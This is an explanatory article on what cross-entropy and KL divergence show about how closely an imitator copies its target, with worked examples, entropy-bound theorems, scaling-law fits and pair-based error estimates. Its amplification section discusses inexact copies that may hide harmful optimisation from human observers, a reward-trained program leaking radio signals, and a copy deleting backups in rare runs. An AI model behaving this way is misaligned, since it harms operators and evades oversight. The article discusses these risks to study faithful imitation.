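# What a small cross-entropy or KL divergence between an imitator and its target guarantees

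## What do cross-entropy and KL divergence measure when one system is trained to imitate another?

Imitation is one of the most common ways to train an AI system. A developer records the responses of another system, which may be a person, a group of people or a slower AI model, and adjusts a new model until it gives those responses high probability. The usual training score is the cross-entropy loss. The part of this loss that comes from the new model's own errors is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Both are averages over many responses. They matter for AI safety because some proposals for trustworthy AI rely on copying a system that people already have reason to trust, and anyone who relies on the copy needs to know how good it is.

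When a model learns to imitate a person answering multiple-choice questions, the person is the target, written P, and the model is the imitator, Q. People don't always answer the same question the same way, so P is a probability distribution over responses to each question. Given a question, Q computes a probability for every possible response and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The questions, perhaps from an exam archive or a help desk log, also follow a distribution, called the query distribution. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) describes the training of language models in these terms, as imitation of a random real-world process on queries from some distribution. The definitions are the same whether a response is a single letter or a long essay.

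### The two parts of the loss

Suppose a person answers a question with A, B or C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the imitator's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The surprise of an answer is minus the logarithm of its probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. An answer with probability 1 has zero surprise, and an answer with probability 0.1 has a surprise of about 2.3 nats.

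Entropy is the average surprise of the person's answers to someone who knows P exactly. Cross-entropy is the average surprise of the same answers to someone who goes by Q instead. The gap between them is the forward KL divergence, KL(P‖Q), the average over the person's answers of the log-ratio of P to Q. Since −ln Q(y) = −ln P(y) + ln[P(y)/Q(y)] for every answer y, averaging both sides over P gives the decomposition:

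cross-entropy = Σ P(y)·[−ln Q(y)] = Σ P(y)·[−ln P(y)] + Σ P(y)·ln[P(y)/Q(y)]

= entropy + KL(P‖Q)

For the three answers the sums come out as follows, in nats.

| Answer | P | Q | Entropy term | Cross-entropy term | Forward KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.250 | 0.358 | 0.108 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.322 | 0.241 | −0.081 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.802 | 0.829 | 0.027 |

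So the loss on this question is 0.829 nats, and 0.802 of that is the person's own unpredictability. The imitator's error accounts for 0.027.

The entry for B is negative because the imitator gives B more probability than the person does, so B is less surprising under the imitator's probabilities. The total can never be negative. McAllester (2023) proves this in the lecture slides *Some Information Theory*, using Jensen's inequality. Under P, the average of −ln(Q/P) is at least −ln of the average of Q/P. The average of Q/P is the sum of Q's probabilities, which is 1, and −ln 1 is 0. So no imitator has an expected loss below the entropy, and only an exact copy of P reaches it.

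These quantities also describe data compression. With the binary code that makes the person's answers shortest on average, the average length is at least the entropy in bits and at most one bit more. If the code is built for Q but used on answers from P, the average length is roughly the cross-entropy. The KL divergence, here about 0.04 bits per answer, is roughly the extra length from building the code for Q instead of P.

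Reverse KL, KL(Q‖P), is the average log-ratio of Q to P over the imitator's responses. In the example it is 0.029 nats, close to the forward value, but in other cases one direction can be small and the other infinite. Training on recorded answers uses the forward direction because a developer can compute the loss from samples of P and the probabilities Q gives them. Reverse KL requires P's probability for each response the imitator produces, which a human target can't provide. McAllester also gives this reason for using the forward direction.

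With many questions, the expected loss is an average over the query distribution. Each question has its own entropy and KL divergence, so the expected loss is the average entropy plus the average KL divergence. The developer estimates it by averaging −ln Q over a finite set of recorded answers.

### Equal losses, unequal errors

If the person instead always answers A, the target has zero entropy. A badly fitted imitator might give A a probability of 0.4366 and split the rest evenly between B and C. Its loss would be −ln 0.4366, or 0.829 nats, the same to three decimal places as the first imitator's. But all of this loss is KL divergence, about 31 times as much as before. The first imitator moved a tenth of the probability from A to B, while this one gives B or C, which its target never gives, 56 per cent of the time. The two cases can't be told apart from the loss alone, and nobody knows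 the entropy of a human target, which would have to be subtracted from the loss to get the KL divergence.

Johnson and colleagues describe a model that predicts heads with probability one half in two different situations. In the first, the coin is fair and the prediction is exactly right. In the second, there are two coins with opposite biases, and the model cannot tell them apart. Suppose, for example, that one lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and that both turn up equally often. The loss is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, in both situations. For the fair coin, all of it is entropy. For the biased pair, 0.325 nats is entropy and 0.368 nats is the model's error. The model would pass a calibration check in both situations, because events to which it gives a probability of one half happen half the time.

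### Copies in iterated amplification

When the target is itself an AI model, training the imitator is usually called distillation, with the target as teacher and the imitator as student. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* distinguishes two uses of the word. In the technical sense, the student learns to match the teacher's full output distribution, with a KL divergence as the training loss. In the everyday sense, a weaker model trains on text that a stronger model has written. Developers do this because it is cheap. According to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, distilling abilities that a model gained through reinforcement learning (training by reward) costs far less than the reinforcement learning itself.

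Iterated amplification also uses distillation, but for tasks too large for one person to perform or judge, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large network. Since there is nobody to imitate on such tasks, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to build the missing target. A person receives a question, breaks it into subquestions, passes each to a copy of the current model, and composes an answer from the replies. The person and the copies together can do somewhat better than the model alone. The model then learns to predict the answers of this combined system, copies of the improved model assist the person in the next round, and the cycle repeats.

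At the start, the model answers at random, so the person gets no useful help, and the model learns only the simple answers that the person can give unaided. Once it has learned those, the person can split slightly harder questions into simple pieces, and the model learns the harder answers too. If all goes well, the final model behaves approximately like an enormous team of copies of the person.

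To save human time, the working version of the scheme includes a second imitator. Christiano and colleagues train it to predict which subquestions the person would ask and how the person would combine the replies. It then takes the person's place in generating the training data. The main model therefore imitates a system in which an imitator has already replaced the human, and errors in either imitator can affect the result. Their experiments cover five algorithmic problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph, with a hand-written procedure in place of the human. The scheme learned to solve them nearly as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers did. This is good evidence that the training cycle can be stable, but little evidence about how faithfully the scheme would imitate people, since no people took part.

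The argument that the scheme is safe concerns the combined system. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, gives it for the version that trains purely by imitation. In the limit, training produces what Paul Christiano calls HCH, a tree of humans who consult humans who consult further humans. There is some hope of making this tree safe because it consists only of people, whom the designers can choose and instruct. But reaching the limit requires a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Christiano's definition, in *Humans consulting HCH*, also assumes a machine that imitates the human perfectly. Even small imitation errors may matter, because according to *Predicting HCH using expert advice*, the best available prediction of one human's answer to one question does not generally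 lead to good predictions of the whole tree.

A real model is an imperfect copy, so the safety argument applies to it only to the extent that the copy is faithful. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Christiano debate this in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. Yudkowsky grants that an exact imitation of a human would have exactly the human's alignment properties. One benefit is that it would not introduce side effects of its own. A system trained by reward to write a program that solves Rubik's Cube might produce one that also leaks radio signals from the computer's memory, since the reward depends only on solving the cube. An exact copy of an honest programmer would write such a program no more often than the programmer does.

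Yudkowsky worries about how fast this protection disappears once the copy is inexact, which he thinks depends on the kind of inexactness. In his view, a copy that behaves just like the original but is slightly less clever keeps most of the protection, while one that merely passes for the original in conversation keeps none, because it may differ in any way that a human observer would miss. Christiano agrees that perfect imitation is implausible and does not rely on it. He hopes for imitators that make plenty of mistakes but do no harmful optimisation of their own, and he expects to need separate methods of oversight and worst-case testing to get them.

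Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, see less danger in imitation. They examine six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten human extinction, including two by Yudkowsky and one by Christiano, and find fault with all six. But an imitator that poses no such threat could still imitate poorly, for example by giving advice that its target would never have given.

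### Four standards for a faithful copy

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as close. "Close" could mean that the imitator gets similar average results, takes rare actions with similar probabilities, behaves similarly on every input, or has similar internal workings.

Most tests of a distilled model record average results, such as the share of questions it gets right or its mean score from a judge. A student can match its teacher's average without matching its answers. If each is right on 80 per cent of the questions, they may fail on entirely different ones. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) therefore measures fidelity separately from accuracy, using both how often student and teacher rank the same answer first and the average KL divergence from teacher to student. Two imitators can agree equally often with their targets on the top answer but differ widely in divergence.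 In the examples above, both imitators rank A first, as their targets do, but one has 31 times the divergence of the other.

Agreement can also arise without copying. Two independently trained models, one right on 90 per cent of the questions and the other on 80, must agree on at least 70 per cent. The 2021 paper controls for this with a second student, which learns by the same procedure from an independent teacher. If the second student agrees with the first teacher as often as the first student does, the agreement comes from general competence.

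Later findings support the distinction between a student's fidelity to its teacher and its accuracy. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students never fully agreed with their teachers on the top answer, although on small datasets the students that agreed more also gained more from distillation. For language models on reasoning tasks, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the second paper measured agreement by the similarity of whole written responses. Neither result gives a reason to infer a student's fidelity from its accuracy.

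Rare acts matter when a system runs many times or when a single act can do great damage. Suppose the combined system, when asked to tidy a server, deletes the only backup once in a million runs, and its copy does so once in a thousand. Their average scores would be almost the same, but an operator with a million servers would lose about one backup with the combined system and about a thousand with the copy.

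Requiring similar behaviour on every input is stricter than requiring it on average over the query distribution. The model that cannot distinguish the two biased coins predicts the overall frequency of heads exactly, but its prediction for each coin is off by 40 percentage points. In amplification, the relevant inputs also include subquestions that no user typed. Christiano and colleagues point out that the training questions have to cover all the subquestions that arise as well as the questions of interest, and they leave the system's designer to construct such a distribution.

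The copy may work differently inside from its target even where their answers agree. Christiano and colleagues expect that the trained model will generally not reproduce the division into subquestions, and may use shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. They consider this flexibility an advantage, because solving the pieces separately can be very inefficient. But it weakens the safety argument, because the reason to trust the tree of humans was that it consisted of humans, and the copy does not. Hubinger therefore adds a check to the imitation loss. Each time the training target changes, a person with access to the model examines it, using tools for reading its internals and deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour.

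## Why does the loss not show how far the imitator is from the target?

Whichever of the four standards a developer uses to judge whether an imitator is faithful, they usually start from the test loss, the loss on recorded answers the imitator was not trained on. The test loss estimates the cross-entropy, which is the sum of the target's entropy and the imitator's error. To show that the error is small, the developer has to show that entropy makes up nearly all of the loss, and this requires a lower bound on the entropy. For long answers, nobody can get a useful lower bound from samples without making assumptions about the target.

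The cross-entropy itself is easy to measure. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) gives the standard guarantee. If the surprise of every answer under Q lies between 0 and F nats, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the average surprise over N test answers is within F·√(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of the true cross-entropy. If F is 1,000 nats and δ is 1 per cent, this margin is about 1.6 nats for a million answers and about 0.05 nats for a billion.

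Since the entropy of a distribution over distinct responses is never negative, the cross-entropy is also an upper bound on the KL divergence. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers generally have to settle for this bound, because the divergence depends on the target's probabilities, which they don't know. The bound can be very loose. A loss of 500 nats per answer shows only that the divergence is between 0 and 500 nats.

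The loss is more useful for comparing two imitators of the same target on the same questions. The target's entropy is the same for both, so it cancels, and the difference between their expected losses equals the difference between their divergences. A developer can therefore learn that one imitator's divergence is 3 nats lower than another's, but not whether either divergence is small.

### Why samples cannot prove that entropy is high

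One way to bound the target's entropy from below is to look for repeated samples. A target that chooses evenly among R responses will typically repeat itself after about √R samples, for the same reason that two people in a small crowd often share a birthday. So if N samples contain no repeat, the target probably has at least about N² responses, and its entropy would be at least about 2 ln N. The samples give no evidence for a higher entropy.

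McAllester and Stratos make this exact in their Theorem 4.1. It covers any method that computes a lower bound on entropy from the pattern of repeats in N samples, meaning how many responses occurred once, how many twice, and so on. The method must be distribution-free, so its bound has to be correct with probability at least 1 − δ whatever the target is. Then for every target, if N is at least 50 and k is any number from 2 upwards, the bound is at most

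ln(2kN²)

with probability at least 1 − δ − 1.01/k. A larger k makes exceptions rarer and raises the ceiling slightly. With a billion samples and k = 100, the ceiling is about 47 nats. A thousand times as many samples would raise it by only 14 nats.

Long answers can carry far more than that. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average surprise of 2.56 nats per token on short stories, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At that rate, a 200-token answer carries about 500 nats. Certifying an entropy of 500 nats from repeats would take more than 10^107 samples.

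In their proof, McAllester and Stratos take any target with more than 2kN² possible responses and build an impostor. The impostor copies the target's probabilities for the kN² most likely responses and spreads the remaining probability evenly over another kN². It has only 2kN² possible responses, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²). No response outside the top kN² has a probability above 1/(kN²) under either distribution, so the chance that any of these appears twice in N samples is only about 1/(2k). When none does, the target and the impostor produce the same patterns of repeats with the same probabilities. A method that is correct for the impostor must report a low number for it, and therefore an equally low number for the target.

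A developer cannot do better by reading the responses as well as counting repeats, as a slightly different construction shows. Suppose an imitator has an entropy of 500 nats and gives a typical response a probability of around e^−500. We draw 10^20 responses from it, put them in a list, and have the target answer by picking from the list uniformly at random.

The target's entropy is ln 10^20, or about 46 nats. A billion samples from it contain about 5 × 10^17 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 10^−20, so the chance of seeing any repeat is about half a per cent. Without a repeat, the samples are a billion independent draws from the imitator, because the list was drawn from the imitator, and no test can distinguish them from the imitator's own output. The imitator's loss on them is about 500 nats, the same as if it were a perfect copy. But the divergence is 500 − 46, or about 454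 nats, and the chance that a given response from the imitator is on the list is around 10^−197.

Any valid method must report at most 46 nats for nearly all samples from such a target. It must therefore also report at most 46 nats for samples from the imitator, even though the imitator's entropy is 500 nats.

Distillation can involve something close to this list. Suppose the teacher is an AI model that makes all its random choices from a 64-bit seed and is otherwise deterministic. It can give at most 2^64 different answers to a question, so its entropy is at most about 44 nats, however long the answers are. A student that fails to work out the seed can diverge from the teacher by hundreds of nats on long answers, but that failure is not a fault we would care about. A divergence this large can therefore be both undetectable and harmless, and the loss does not show whether a given one is harmless.

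A lower bound on entropy would also limit every future model, since none could have an expected loss below it. McAllester and Stratos compare such a bound to a proof that superintelligence does not exist, and they are not surprised that such proofs are out of reach.

The loss can show how far the imitator is from the target under some assumptions about the target's structure. The simplest is that the target has few possible responses. McAllester and Stratos cite earlier work in which about n/ln n samples are enough to estimate the entropy of a target with n responses. This works for a multiple-choice exam if the developer can ask the person the same question many times, but not for essays, because there are too many possible essays to collect enough samples. Another common assumption, which Chen and colleagues make in their theory of language-model training, is that some setting of the imitator's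 parameters reproduces the target exactly. This excludes the target with the list, because no practical network could store 10^20 arbitrary texts. It is hard to see how anyone could check this assumption for a human target.

The theorem limits what can be guaranteed, but an estimate without a guarantee may still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos tested this on pairs of artificial variables whose mutual information, the amount one variable reveals about the other, was known. In the hardest case the true value was 106.3 nats. The difference between two cross-entropies gave an estimate of 104.2, while the best method based on lower bounds gave 62. The cross-entropy method did well because its models suited the data, which an experimenter can arrange in an artificial test.

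### One answer per question

The entropy of a yes-or-no answer is at most 0.693 nats. A developer could estimate the entropy of short answers like these by asking a person the same question a thousand times and counting each answer. But in many training sets each question appears only once, so the developer can't estimate the entropy this way from the training data.

Suppose a person answers a million different questions once each, half the answers are "yes", and nobody can find a pattern in them. The person may have flipped a fair coin for every question, or may have a firm opinion on each one, with the opinions split evenly in a way that looks random from outside. The recorded answers look the same in both cases. An imitator that always gives "yes" a probability of one half is perfect if the person flipped coins, but if the person has firm opinions, all of its loss is error.

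Barber (2020) proves this formally in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* Suppose a statistician uses the recorded answers to compute an interval for the probability of "yes" on a new question. The interval is required to contain the true probability at least 90 per cent of the time, on average over new questions, whatever the target is. Barber shows that if questions never repeat, such an interval must also contain the answer itself, coded as 0 or 1, at least 90 per cent of the time.

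For a person who flips a fair coin, the interval must therefore include 0 at least 80 per cent of the time, and the same is true of 1. Barber's second theorem shows that the interval's average length in this case is at least 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. This limit does not depend on the number of questions, so more data does not help. The statistician could achieve the same average length by ignoring the data and reporting the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time.

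Johnson and colleagues apply this to generative models. They conclude that, without assumptions about the target, it is generally impossible to tell how close the model is to the truth from a dataset with one answer per question. Two independent answers to each question would make this possible, as would access to the teacher's own probabilities.

Assuming that similar questions have similar probabilities of "yes" also helps, because the statistician can then average over neighbouring questions. How much it helps depends on how many features it takes to describe a question. Barber cites the best achievable rate under a standard smoothness condition. With ten features, the error shrinks as the number of questions to the power −1/12, so halving it takes 4,096 times as many questions. A language model also relies on similarities between questions, of kinds it learns in training. This is often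 reasonable, but the resulting estimates are only as reliable as the assumption that the person treats those questions alike.

### Reading the entropy off a scaling curve

Developers often estimate entropy by extrapolation. They train many language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, fit a curve called a scaling law to the losses, and calculate where the curve would level off for an infinitely large model with infinite data. The target is whatever process produces the text, which in most of these studies is people writing on the internet.

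The best-known example comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models and fitted the formula

loss = E + A/M^α + B/D^β

where M is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of training tokens. The term with M is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the term with D is the penalty for limited training. Both go to zero as M and D grow, which leaves the constant E. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69 nats per token and wrote that it should correspond to the entropy of natural text. Others still read it this way. *Effective Frontiers* (2026), for instance, defines E as the irreducible entropy of the data and calls the rest of the loss reducible.

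If this reading is right, the two other terms give the divergence between the model and its target, but their size depends heavily on the fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, refitted the same formula and got an E of 1.82. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped before reaching the best fit. The original paper had also added error by rounding the exponent β from 0.2849 to 0.28.

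Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the three sets of constants give the following values in nats per token.

| Fit | Constant E | Implied excess | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.690 | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.693 | 0.227 | 1.921 |
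| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.157 | 1.974 |

The predicted losses are within 3 per cent of each other, but the implied excess, which is supposed to be the model's error, falls by more than a third from the top row to the bottom. Over 500 tokens, it would be 123 nats with the printed constants and 78 with the refit. Nearly all of the drop comes from the term for limited training data. The refit is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.03 for E, so an interval of two standard errors extends 0.06 nats in each direction.

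Scaling laws are still useful for their main purpose, deciding how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. The refit supports training on about 20 tokens per parameter, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with Chinchilla, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that advice robust. The advice depends on how the loss changes over the range that people can test, while reading the entropy from the curve depends on the limit it approaches far outside that range.

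Better fitting alone may not settle the constant. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of results, including that of Besiroglu and colleagues, and searched for curves that fit the data at least as well as the one from the standard procedure. When extended to 300 times the largest amount of computing in the data, these curves gave estimates of the computing needed to reach the same loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. This was partly because the standard procedure had missed the best fit. But in an artificial example, two curves both within 1 per cent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

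The estimated entropy also depends on the formula fitted to the losses. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on computer code and fitted two formulas to the same losses. The estimate was 0.2193 with the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used, and zero with a more flexible one called Farseer. They then trained three more models with a larger computing budget to check the formulas. The lowest loss among these was 0.254, and the part due to the model's error is either 0.034 or all of it, depending on the formula. An entropy of zero would imply that a good enough model could predict every comment and variable name, which is hard to believe. Yet Farseer fitted the losses better, with an average error of 0.82 per cent against 1.03, and its prediction was closer for each of the three check models.

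### Error that larger models never remove

Even a perfectly fitted curve would only show where the loss of one family of models levels off. If no model in the family can reproduce the target (this is called misspecification), some error remains at any model size and with any amount of data, and the fit includes that error in E. For example, the loss of the model that can't tell two biased coins apart would level off at 0.693 nats. Someone looking at the curve would mistake all of that for the entropy, although more than half of it is error.

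For language models, one source of such error is the limit on how much earlier text a model can use. Hoffmann and colleagues define their ideal predictor with a maximum sequence length, so anything that could be predicted only from text beyond that limit counts as entropy. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) had four models predict web text with increasing amounts of context. The average surprise per character was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, although on poems it did seem to level off. The web text results are consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character goes to zero as the context grows without limit, but they do not establish it. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that entropy estimates for language converge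 extremely slowly, so researchers cannot yet tell whether the trends they observe would continue in much longer texts.

Comparing several models does not expose an error that they all share. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, study groups of similar models, many of which differ only in the random choices made during training. Where the models disagree, at least some of them must be wrong, and averaging their predictions reduces the loss. But if every model makes the same mistake, they agree and the average is no better. To calculate the size of this shared error, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues need a value for the entropy, so the original problem remains.

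### How large is the entropy of text?

For decades, the usual estimate of the entropy of printed English was about 1 bit (0.69 nats) per character. It came from a game in which Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text. In 2026, Zhong and colleagues used Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, to measure 2.56 nats per token on 925 Reddit stories. This is close to the older estimate, since a token is roughly three or four characters long. Zhong and colleagues note that a figure measured with a model is a cross-entropy, so it is only an upper bound on the true entropy.

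They also give a figure that does not come from a model's loss on the text. They had a language model divide each story into at most four chunks, divide each chunk again, and so on down to single tokens or small groups of them. The chunk sizes roughly matched those from random division, which has an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token. If real stories divided this randomly, their entropy would be at least 2.5 nats per token, because a story that determines its own division must carry at least as much information as the division does. Nearly all of the 2.56 nats would then be entropy. Zhong and colleagues don't claim this, and matching sizes would not be enough to justify it. The divisions could be predictable in other ways, so the claim would again require an assumption about the target's structure.

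Ravanbakhsh and colleagues arrive at a much lower value, 0.317 nats per byte, for web text collected in August 2026, and they repeat their calculations for values from 0.260 to 0.334. The two studies do not contradict each other, because stories may be harder to predict than web pages, and because one figure is a measured loss while the other is the assumed limit of a curve. A byte is about one character of English, and Scheibner and colleagues counted an average of 4.79 characters per token for one model on web text, so the range is about 1.25 to 1.60 nats per token. Its width of 0.35 nats is larger than the error that any of the three sets of constants implies for Chinchilla.

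## How can the divergence be measured more directly?

A developer cannot calculate the divergence from recorded answers alone, but can often measure it if they can choose the target, inspect its internals or question it again.

### Targets with no entropy

A target that always gives the same response to the same query has zero entropy, so the imitator's expected loss equals the divergence. Calculators and language models that pick the most probable token at every step are targets of this kind. If the test loss is 0.05 nats per answer, the divergence is also 0.05 nats, up to sampling error. By Jensen's inequality, the imitator then gives the target's response an average probability of at least e^−0.05, or about 95 per cent.

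A developer can make almost any language model deterministic by having it always pick the most probable token, but this creates a new target. If a teacher answers A, B or C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its deterministic version always answers A. A student that copies this version exactly has a loss of zero, but its divergence from the original teacher is infinite because it assigns zero probability to B and C, which the teacher sometimes answers.

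Other targets are only partly deterministic. A sum has one right answer, but people word it in many ways, and the wording adds entropy. Scoring only the number removes this entropy but ignores any errors in the rest of the response.

### Targets with readable probabilities

If the target is an AI model, the developer can often read the probability it gives to any response. Chen and colleagues call this an exception to their general point that nobody can estimate the divergence. The developer can then draw responses from the target and average the log-ratio ln[P(y)/Q(y)] over them. With enough samples, this average approaches the forward KL divergence.

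Estimating the divergence this way may take many samples. In the three-answer example with a divergence of 0.027 nats, the log-ratio is 0.154 for A, −0.405 for B and 0 for C. Its standard deviation is 0.22 nats, about eight times the divergence. The developer needs about 6,800 samples to get a standard error of a tenth of the divergence. A small sample with too many Bs gives a negative estimate, although the true divergence can't be negative.

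Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce this noise for models that write one token at a time. They still sample responses from the target. But at each position they compute the exact divergence between the two models' distributions over the next token, and then add these up along the response:

KL(P‖Q) = average over responses y from P of Σ_t KL( P(next token | y_1…y_{t−1}) ‖ Q(next token | y_1…y_{t−1}) )

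No term in the sum is negative, so the estimate can't be either. The extra computation is small because the models already compute a probability for every possible next token. Both models must use the same set of tokens.

Amini and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, before and after training it to write positive film reviews. The divergence from the trained model to the original was 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, averaged over the prompts, the estimate's standard deviation was 0.16 nats for the plain average and 0.11 for the new method. The new method therefore needs about half as many samples for the same precision.

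A popular alternative from John Schulman adds Q(y)/P(y) − 1 to each log-ratio. The added term averages to zero in theory and keeps every estimate from going negative. In the experiment, this method gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. The ratio Q/P was very large for some negative reviews, which the old model would readily write but the new one hardly ever does.

An estimate can also be badly wrong when rare responses are missing from the test set. Chen and colleagues discuss a target with two possible answers, one of them rare. Say the rare answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the training set contains 1,000 answers. There is a 37 per cent chance that the training set doesn't include the rare answer. If it doesn't, the imitator that fits the data best gives that answer a probability of zero, which makes the divergence infinite. But a test set of 1,000 fresh answers also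 has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. In that case every log-ratio is ln 0.999, and the estimated divergence is −0.001 nats.

The method of Amini and colleagues would detect this error because it sums over all possible next tokens, including those that never appear in the samples. It would miss an error that occurs only after an opening the target rarely writes, because few or no samples would include that opening.

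Because a mean can depend heavily on a few unseen cases, it helps to look at the whole distribution of log-ratios. Chen and colleagues define a coverage profile, the share of the target's responses that are at least N times as probable under the target as under the imitator. This share is easier to estimate than the mean of a quantity with no upper limit. If none of 1,000 samples from the target has a ratio above 100, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 0.3 per cent of the target's responses do, but can't tell from the samples how large those ratios are.

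None of this works for iterated amplification, even if every part of the combined system is a model with readable probabilities. The person or model in charge could reach the same answer through countless sets of subquestions, and the developer would have to add up the probabilities of all of them to get the answer's probability. The same problem arises when a teacher writes out its reasoning before answering and the student learns only the answers.

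### Targets that can answer twice

People can't report their own probabilities, but they can often answer a question again. Johnson and colleagues use repeated answers to separate a target's entropy from an imitator's error. They compare the imitator to a student who may peek at someone else's answer. A student who already knows everything about how people answer gains nothing by peeking. So they train the imitator on pairs of independent answers to the same question, with the usual cross-entropy loss, and check whether the first answer changes its prediction of the second.

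In the earlier coin example, two flips of the same coin can distinguish the fair coin from the two coins that land heads 90 and 10 per cent of the time, something single flips could not do.

| | Fair coin | Two biased coins |
|---|---|---|
| First flip is heads | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both flips are heads | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Second is heads, given that the first was | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Variance from the formula below | 0 | 0.16 |

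For an answer y, let Q₁(y) be the imitator's probability that the first answer is y, and Q₂(y | y) its probability that the second is y when the first was. Johnson and colleagues estimate the imitator's squared error on y as

V(y) = Q₁(y) · [Q₂(y | y) − Q₁(y)]

For the biased coins, this is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. Its square root, 0.4, matches the error of 40 percentage points on each coin.

The formula is exact if the imitator's predictions of pairs are calibrated, meaning that pairs it gives a 41 per cent probability occur 41 per cent of the time. Johnson and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to what they call second-order calibration. This requires that, for each group of questions the imitator can't tell apart, its prediction equals the average of the target's probabilities and its reported variance equals the variance of those probabilities.

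The guarantee therefore applies to questions as a group. Among questions with a reported variance of at most v, at least 95 per cent have a target probability within √(v/0.05) of the prediction. A variance of 0.0001 gives a margin of 4.5 percentage points, while a variance of 0.16 gives a margin wider than the whole scale from 0 to 1. Even when the variance is small, the guarantee doesn't identify which questions are the exceptions.

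Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. With so many labels per image, they could estimate the target's probabilities directly and compute the actual error. They also made a harder version with extra classes and scrambled image centres. The table compares the better of their two pair-trained models with an ensemble of eight ordinary networks, which uses the variance among the networks to estimate error. Squared errors are summed over the classes.

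| Images | Method | Estimated squared error | Actual squared error | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Pair training | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.15 |
| Original | Ensemble | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.15 |
| Harder | Pair training | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.65 |
| Harder | Ensemble | 0.014 | 0.148 | 0.65 |

The ensemble's estimate stayed at 0.014 while the ensemble's actual divergence more than quadrupled, because the networks shared most of their errors. The pair-trained model's estimate followed its error closely in both versions.

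Squared error is of little use for longer answers. The target and the imitator both give any particular essay a probability close to zero, so the difference between their probabilities is also close to zero, even for a poor imitator. Johnson and colleagues instead use the ratio Q₁(y)/Q₂(y | y), which equals 1 if the imitator's probability for y is exactly right and falls towards 0 as peeking makes more difference. For a calibrated imitator, 1 minus the average ratio is an upper limit on how often it gives responses that the target never would.

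They tried this on a model trained to make true statements about the digits of π, in varied wording. The model had not learned digit 2,506. The ratio was 0.29 for the statement that this digit was six and 0.53 for the safer guess that it was even. Over the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually slightly below the limit. But some malformed statements had ratios of 10,000 or more, which is impossible for a calibrated model. Calibration over all pairs of texts is hard to achieve, which is the method's main weakness for language.

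Another experiment on imitating safe behaviour used a simple grid world in which experts crossed a frozen lake. The experts always avoided a patch of unsafe ice that the imitator could see only half the time. An ordinary imitator would learn to cross at random when it couldn't see the patch. The pair-trained imitator, using the ratio as a filter, rejected every path across the lake in those cases and walked around it.

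A developer can also use pairs of answers to check an imitator that is not calibrated, or that never trained on pairs. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the target's probability of "yes" and q the imitator's, and count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. If y₁ and y₂ are independent answers from the target to the same question, the product (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) averages exactly (p − q)². When q is one half, the product is 0.25 if the answers agree and −0.25 if they differ. Two flips of a fair coin agree half the time, so the product averages 0. Two flips of one of the biased coins agree 82 per cent of the time, so it averages 0.16. Johnson and colleagues use this product to correct an imitator's reported variances without assuming anything about the target. Barber's impossibility result does not apply because it concerns data with one answer per question.

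However, the two answers must be independent. Johnson and colleagues suggest getting them from two randomly chosen experts, which makes the target the group rather than any one expert. If every expert is certain but they disagree, the method counts their disagreement as entropy.

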